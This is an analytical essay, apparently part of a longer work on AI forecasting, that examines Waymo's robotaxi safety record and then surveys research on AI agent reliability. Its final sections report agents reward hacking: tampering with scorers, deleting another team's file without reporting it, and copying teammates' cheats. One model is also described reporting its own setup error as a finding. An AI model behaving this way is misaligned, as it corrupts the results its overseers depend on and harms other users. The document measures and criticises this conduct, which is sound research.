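Most of the evidence that Waymo's cars are safe came from the passenger service itself. Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver before its cars had driven the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. In 2020, the year it opened its Phoenix service to everyone, its cars drove about 74,000 driverless miles there, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. At that pace, 275 million miles would have taken about 3,700 years.

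Waymo first tested its cars with trained operators behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of this supervised driving, which was enough to detect moderate or large differences in how often minor collisions happen. It was far too little to compare death rates, since human drivers would cause fewer than 0.1 deaths over that distance. For rarer events, Waymo relied partly on simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

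Starting small limited how much harm the cars could do if Waymo was wrong about their safety. If they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would still have had less than a 1% chance of killing anyone over 74,000 miles, but they would have killed about 30 people over the distance they have now driven.

The service then grew in stages. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and drove only 70,000 driverless miles there in the first year. It added Los Angeles in 2023 and drove only 140,000 in the first year. It didn't offer freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025. By November 2026, it operated in 15 cities. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes an expansion process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Throughout, the cars have been able to send remote staff requests for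 help with confusing situations.

As driverless cars covered more miles, researchers could study rarer and more serious crashes. The early entries below come from Waymo (2023) and from *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023).

| When | Driverless miles | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74,000 that year | Almost nothing on its own |
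| Early 2023 | 1 million | Two collisions serious enough to report to police |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries than human drivers |
| Early 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but no separate result for deaths |

Waymo uses this record to check the judgment it made before each release. The drawback is that launching in stages means experimenting on the public, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

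### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*) is the main peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. It also separates them by whether anyone reported an injury, whether an airbag deployed, and whether police recorded a serious injury or a death. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so comparing these outcomes is fairer than comparing counts of all collisions.

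The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate by nearly half. They also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

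The human benchmark counts each vehicle involved in a crash, rather than counting the crash once. If two drivers who have each gone 100 miles hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the rate per driver. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the number of crashes instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

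Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, 92% fewer with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes was less certain. Human drivers would have had about 12 of these crashes over the same distance, so Waymo must have had about two. With a count that small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

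The latest figures on Waymo's safety website run through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals follow from the numbers of Waymo crashes (about 183, 80 and 3), assuming the human rates are exact. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury figure would be a 74% reduction instead of 82%.

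The gains vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 169 predicted. Most of these rear-end crashes were probably other drivers hitting the Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Better software can prevent only some crashes of this kind.

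The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo's results because the company didn't write it. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of hundreds of robotaxi incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged 78% too minor to report. That left Waymo with 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

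Insurance claims offer another comparison, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety features.

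All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same city streets.

### What can the record show about deaths?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires. At its current pace of over 4 million miles a week, the company must have passed that mark in July 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if the fleet has killed no one. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

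Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, so at most three of the crashes in its comparison were fatal. That number could rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown when it can't get a police report in time. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so the record provides very little evidence about whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

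Teoh and colleagues provide a more informative, local benchmark. They counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operates. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if all three of Waymo's most serious crashes were fatal, its rate would be half the human one, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. One fatal crash or none would be enough to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would fall just short.

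Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers, but the company is right that it can't yet show this from deaths alone. It has published its fatal-crash benchmark in advance and plans to make the comparison once it expects to have enough miles to detect a difference. This is good practice because it makes it harder to stop counting when the results happen to look good.

### Criticisms of the comparison

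Waymo employees wrote both Kusano papers, and the IIHS study also relies on mileage that Waymo publishes. The company replies that the crashes come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Hiding an injury crash would also be risky because the other people involved could report it. Waymo's interest in the result is a greater concern for the benchmark, which required many choices, than for the crash counts.

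The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on how the human crash rate is calculated. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than a human rate of 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 1.27, because they didn't adjust for unreported crashes and averaged over the whole urban area instead of the streets that Waymo uses most. They still found 76% fewer injury crashes. For reportable crashes of all severities, the reduction in San Francisco was 35%, while in Austin, where both samples were small, Waymo's rate was 3% higher. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, and most of these comparisons favor it even without them.

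Another complaint is that drunk and distracted drivers make the human average a low standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) instead used human Uber drivers in San Francisco for comparison, and found that robotaxis with a safety driver aboard crashed at a similar rate. Waymo defends using the human average, saying that it wants to measure its effect on the driving that actually happens and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both standards are legitimate, but the taxi driver is the better comparison if a Waymo replaces a taxi.

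*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people as they expand. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars that are slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. Reimer seems right about what the public will demand, but waiting for cars that safe could lead to more deaths.

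Waymo's miles could also be easier than human miles. Excluding freeways for both and weighting by location corrects for much of this difference. Weather is less of a concern because neither the Waymo miles nor the human miles include much snow. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, but this may make its cars look less safe than they are, since crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

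Many of the cars are empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Only six of those 31 caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries at the rate for occupied cars, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from about 75% to 66%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. Empty cars therefore explain some of the injury reduction but not most of it. They also add traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger.

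Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous, since remote staff can step in when the cars have trouble. Waymo replies that these staff provide information to help the car understand its surroundings, and that an outside audit found its program in line with good practice. The crash statistics cover the cars and remote staff together, regardless of which deserves the credit, so they might not hold if Waymo cut the number of staff per car.

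Waymo kept changing the software as the miles accumulated, so no single version has driven all 271 million. The company says that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that recent driving dominates the total. Over a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes through March, the same reduction as through the previous December and the following June. This suggests that updates haven't made the cars much worse on average, but it can't rule out that the next update will.

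### Failures that crash rates miss

In November 2026, two kinds of failure got Waymo into trouble with regulators even though its crash statistics were excellent.

Waymo's driverless cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025, after installing a fix on every affected car by November 17. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA hasn't reached a conclusion.

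The other problem was freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after some of its cars drove into these zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It started bringing freeway rides back in late July. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it starting November 11. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

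The school-bus recall filing reported no collisions, and Waymo says that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries either. These incidents would therefore not appear in Waymo's crash rates, which exclude freeways anyway. But a car that passes a stopped school bus could hit a child who steps out. If one bus in 10,000 has a child in the way as the car passes, a fleet could pass thousands of buses before the problem appeared in its crash statistics, and the first crash might kill someone.

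Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because that requires knowing how many stopped buses and construction closures its cars handled correctly. Miles driven are a poor substitute for that number. Ten failures in 100,000 encounters would be a much less serious problem than ten in 100.

These cases also weaken the argument that fixing a fault in every car at once will make a fleet steadily safer. Waymo twice sent fixes to its whole fleet, and the regulators say similar incidents continued. More supervised testing might have helped, but stopped school buses and freeway closures are probably too uncommon for a short trial to include many.

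### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how much a single severe failure can matter. In October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate without full mileage figures. They count the San Francisco crash as one of two that were each enough to shut down a driverless program. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

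A crash like Cruise's counts in an average as one injury crash among many. The public and regulators also considered what the car did after the impact, when a human driver would probably have realized that someone was underneath. A small fleet can look safe on average because it has been lucky enough not to have had a crash like this yet.

There is much less public evidence about the safety of Tesla's driverless service. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. Tesla has to report its crashes to NHTSA, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies don't have to report their miles or whether those miles involved a human driver. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues found that other companies release very limited figures or none, so the researchers could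 compare only Waymo with human drivers.

Tesla's crash count can't show whether its service is safer than human drivers without the mileage, because ten crashes would be an excellent record over 100 million miles and a terrible one over 100,000. Waymo's results can't show this either, since Tesla uses different software and sensors. The bet on short AGI timelines that includes a limit on major mistakes by Tesla's software would therefore be hard to settle from public data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. Its results agree with Waymo's in finding fewer crashes at intersections and fewer involving a single vehicle, as a share of the total. But this method can't distinguish a safe company from a dangerous one with the same mix of crashes.

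### What does this history suggest about AI forecasts?

Google's cars were on public roads by 2010, but Waymo's driverless service didn't open to everyone until a decade later, and it stayed tiny for years after that. A forecast of driverless taxis within three years of the early demonstrations would have been far too early.

Karpathy's "march of nines", which he described in October 2025, is one explanation for this gap. If each additional nine of reliability takes equal work, then at his Tesla team's pace of two or three nines in five years, going from 90% to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years. Progress would be steady, but an observer would notice little of it after the first two years or so, when the failure rate would already have fallen from 10% to 1%.

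That fits the decade from 2010 to 2020 quite well, but it is a weak test because one can choose the number of nines afterwards to match. Waymo's record since then doesn't show a nine being added at regular intervals. Its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles and 82% fewer after 271 million. An 82% reduction is about three-quarters of a nine in Karpathy's units, and the reduction hardly changed while the total distance grew 38-fold.

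There are two possible explanations for this. Waymo may have been improving all along and using the improvement to drive in harder places, such as new cities and busier streets, without crashing more. Or it may be close to the limit of what better driving can achieve, since Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo wasn't the main contributor to 54 of its 64 reportable crashes. Crash rates alone don't show which is right, and neither explanation shows how much work it takes to add another nine of reliability.

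Waymo grew quickly without needing another tenfold drop in its injury rate first. It went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. Once the cars were reliable enough for regulators and passengers to accept on city streets, the company could add cars and cities quickly. If AI agents have a similar threshold, rapid adoption could surprise people who extrapolate from years of slow growth, just as the slow adoption of driverless cars surprised people who extrapolated from the first demonstrations.

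Extrapolating from Waymo's years of fast growth didn't work either. eWeek suggested that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 if its growth continued, but in November 2026 it was providing just over half a million. The freeway ban suggests that growth can slow because each new kind of road brings situations where the cars may be far less reliable than on familiar streets.

In 2019, when carmakers were pushing back their dates for self-driving cars, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that AGI must be much further away than self-driving. His reasoning was that driving is only one of the things people can do, and it was taking this long even though the industry had spent billions of dollars on it.

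This inference works only if AGI has to include driving or another task in which mistakes are as dangerous. Since 2019, AI has gone from writing passable paragraphs to solving famous mathematical problems, while driverless cars still drive into roadworks. Progress in mathematics didn't depend on progress in driving, because failed proofs hurt nobody. Brooks's argument has therefore been a poor forecast of peak capability. It is more persuasive about unsupervised work in which one mistake can be a disaster. For that work, it is sensible to allow for a decade between demonstration and deployment, though Waymo's growth shows that such a delay can end.

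Running a driverless service is still far from transforming transport. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would take about 14 years to match the country's total.

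## How reliable are AI agents today?

The best agents at the end of 2026 succeed on most well-defined computer tasks, but a person still usually has to fix what they produce on open-ended work. Nobody knows how often they do serious damage, because it is rare and the public tests are too small to measure it. Users have noticed the ordinary failures, and unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

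Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They concluded that accuracy had improved greatly over two years but reliability had improved only slightly. The individual measurements are valuable, but the conclusion depends heavily on how the team combined them into one score.

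### How the tests worked

The first of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as searching the web and reading an attached file. People typically get more than 90% of them right. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of these questions.

Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. In these tasks, an agent works for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. It succeeds only if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state.

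Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero where they could, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Results still varied, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change what a model writes. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, so those ran at their defaults. That difference could make some newer models look less consistent than older ones.

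To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed data formats, such as the format of times in the airline's database, and introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of the agent's tool calls.

The fault test was milder than that 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. The rewording test also had a flaw. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, but one rewording gives away the capital by asking about Paris.

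After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the transcripts, looked for broken rules (such as refunding too much money or skipping an identity check), and rated how serious the errors were.

### How the scores work

These are five of the study's measures. In the formulas, p is the agent's success rate on a task, c is its stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

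| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks | Always succeeding or always failing at a given task |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ original accuracy, capped at 1 | Coping with different wording |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | Knowing which results are wrong |
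| Predictability (Brier score) | 1 − average of (c − y)² | Confidence that matches results |
| Safety | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity | Rare and minor violations |

Suppose two agents both succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. Its Brier score is 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second agent reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97. A business could accept the second agent's confident results and check only the rest.

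Five runs give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average because so few runs often make it look more consistent than it is.

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency and robustness are each the average of three parts, so whether an agent gets the same result each time counts for only one-ninth of the total. The rest of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that gets the right answer by a different route hasn't failed, though these differences matter for auditing and budgeting.

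The overall score excludes safety because rare failures would barely affect the total. If safety counted for a quarter of it, agent C's deletions on one task in a thousand would lower its score by only 0.00025, and a slight improvement in how consistently it spends money could cancel that out. The researchers instead treat any decline in safety as breaking a hard constraint. This is sensible, but their headline trend therefore doesn't measure how much harm agents do.

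### What the tests found

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models from all three companies had similar scores.

Consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

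Most models handled faults and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where several models became much less accurate. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, but an agent searching the web can misread a question slightly and search for the wrong thing.

Calibration has improved a lot, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA. But all the models were overconfident on τ-bench, where only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better than chance at identifying their failures. Most models could do this to some extent on GAIA, but this ability hasn't noticeably improved over time and has worsened in some of the latest models. An agent may therefore estimate accurately that it fails 20% of tasks without being able to identify which ones.

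The safety results were better, with recent models breaking far fewer rules than earlier ones. Most of the violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The overall score probably exaggerates how far reliability lags. Robustness to faults and to changed formats makes up two-ninths of the score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, so they had little room to improve. The score also leaves out the improvement in safety.

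Outcome consistency has a stranger problem, which is that it can fall when an agent gets better. Suppose an old model always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60. A new model still solves those 40 every time and solves each of the other 60 half the time:

| | Accuracy | Failure rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% | 1.0 |
| New model | 70% | 30% | 0.4 |

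The new model does at least as well on every task and fails half as often, but its consistency score has dropped by more than half. Someone who trusted the old model with 40 tasks can use the new one for the same 40 and be no worse off.

In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues explain that accuracy is roughly how often an agent fails, while reliability is about how it fails. They designed their reliability measures so that gains in accuracy wouldn't automatically count as gains in reliability. That choice is legitimate, and they settled on the measures before running the experiments, so they didn't pick them to fit the conclusion. But in ordinary speech, being reliable includes failing rarely, and in that sense agents have become more reliable simply by becoming more accurate.

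The best-supported part of their claim is that agents have improved much more at solving tasks than at repeating their successes or recognizing their failures, both of which are necessary for unsupervised work.

### What the tests could have missed

The study is too small to detect rare failures reliably. Five runs per task gives 825 ordinary runs per model on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench. If an agent destroyed data once in 1,000 runs, the study would have a 44% chance of missing it on GAIA and an 88% chance on τ-bench. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over 130 runs is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 43. Repeated runs of the same task also aren't independent, so the study can rule out even less than these figures suggest.

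Even common failures are hard to measure precisely with 26 tasks. For an agent with 80% accuracy, the choice of tasks alone can produce a 95% margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points.

Using an AI judge for safety also limits how low a violation rate can be reliably measured. If GPT-4o wrongly reported a serious violation in 1% of clean runs, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real violation by an agent whose true violation rate was one in 1,000. People would have to review the alarms before anyone could quote a rate that low.

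Mistakes in the benchmarks also distort measurements of reliability. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the flawed airline tasks, accuracy rose considerably, and the agents also looked better calibrated, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident. If 1% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that makes no mistakes will score 99%, so the benchmark can't show that any agent has reached 99.9%.

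The study also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. A different scaffold might make the same model much more reliable, or less so, just as the setup greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test commercial agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Finally, the tasks were short. The researchers gave agents five minutes for each τ-bench task and ten for each GAIA task, while many of the jobs that companies want to automate take hours. (METR's measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer are in the next section.)

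### Would higher accuracy be enough?

One objection is that reliability will stop being a problem as agents become more accurate. If an agent is right 99% of the time, people may accept the remaining errors, even if they are completely unpredictable.

The objection is largely correct about consistency. An agent's outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy, because the lowest score occurs when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. At 60% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but at 99% it has to be at least 0.96. Predictability also improves almost automatically, since an agent that is nearly always right can report 99% confidence every time and get an excellent Brier score.

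High accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, because an agent could score 99% on tasks as a benchmark words them and much lower when customers word them differently. It guarantees even less about how severe the failures are. Agent C would still be dangerous if it succeeded on 99% of tasks but half of its failures deleted files. An agent can also break a rule while completing a task successfully. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. This does no harm if the caller is the real customer, but a thief who had the reference could change the booking too.

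They reply that 99% falls short of the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability they want for high-stakes autonomous work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. The AI progress of 2026 is a reason to treat that prediction with caution.

They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so they don't believe a straight-line extrapolation of their own data. They point out that it would lead to the opposite conclusion. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models and 18 months of releases, it gave 100% reliability in about three years.

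The data can't settle the matter yet, because two years of noisy scores would fit either steady or slowing improvement. Suppose an agent's score is 0.85. If it rises by 0.05 a year, it will reach 1 in three years. If the shortfall of 0.15 instead shrinks by a third every year, the score still rises by 0.05 in the first year, but it takes about 12 years to get within 0.001 of 1.

An agent could get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability and still fail tasks, as long as it failed the same ones every time and said so.

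### Newer models on real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work that they and their colleagues do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have all released stronger ones since.

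Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would automate a task only if a model met all of its requirements, and Hong and colleagues say that the work on every one of these tasks would have been sent back or revised if a person had submitted it.

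Meeting every requirement of a task is a demanding standard. A model that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten only about 60% of the time.

Some of the mistakes were easy to see. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still put too much information in a graph, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. Astra made a subtler mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

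Astra's mistake is more worrying for unsupervised work, because a manager can reject a cluttered graph at a glance, but a false finding looks much like a true one until someone examines the experiment. The mistake also suggests that Mollick was a little too generous when he wrote that simple errors were no longer the problem with a slightly newer model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

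Eleven tasks from one unusual employer are limited evidence. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task, which it has partly automated, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult but makes the score a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work AI could take over.

The scores also don't separate unreliability from lack of ability. Like agent B, a model that makes poor design choices every time can't do the task. Epoch's results are good evidence that benchmarks overstate how ready agents are for real jobs, but weaker evidence that agents fail at random.

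Agents are also unreliable at freelance work, where the standard is stricter. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, about six times the 2.5% that the best agent achieved when the index came out. Fable 5's work was still worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

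Agents do far better on well-defined programming tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

The task that Fable never solved accounts for three of its five failures, which leaves two failures in 60 runs on the other tasks. So it solved at least 18 of the 21 tasks all three times, for an outcome consistency of at least 0.92. On this kind of work, Fable behaves more like agent B than agent A, with one task it can't do and few random failures. The test is small and covers a narrow field, but it suggests that low consistency isn't a permanent feature of AI agents.

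### How often do agents cheat?

All of these success rates are accurate only if the successes are genuine. Agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, cheating to pass an automated check instead of doing the work. Suppose an agent passes 95 checks out of 100 but cheated on four of those it passed. Its real failure rate is 9%, almost twice the measured 5%.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another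 team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between neighboring models in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, so a buyer's choice of model matters. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

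Astra cheated on 0.8% of tasks, so it has about two nines of reliability (99.2%) at not cheating. At that rate, a business running 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about eight cheats daily. The actual number could be much lower if the business's tasks offered fewer chances to cheat, or higher if its agents worked under more pressure. The tracker also counts every cheat equally, whether the agent fudged a test or deleted a colleague's file.

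Other testers define cheating differently. UK AISI counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an AI monitor to find these cases and treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some. Under this definition, an agent that deleted the shared file might not count as cheating if no rule mentioned other teams' files.

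The same agents can also cheat at very different rates in different situations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted.

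After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a different problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid's results are a problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time and then deploys them in teams. The zero-failure calculations assume that failures are independent, but in Vaid's results one failure causes others. A company could see almost no cheating in thousands of tasks by an agent working alone, and then have most of a team cheat at around the same time.

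### Why the rates aren't comparable

An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another without any contradiction, because each test counts different things as failures:

| Test | Result | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kryukov and Petrov | Fable 5.1 failed 8% of runs | Not solving a set programming task |
| Hong and colleagues | The best models missed 35% of requirements | Work that Epoch wouldn't accept from an employee |
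| Center for AI Safety | Fable 5 failed on 84% of projects | Work worse than a paid professional's |
| Gray Swan | Models cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Gaming the task or crossing a boundary |
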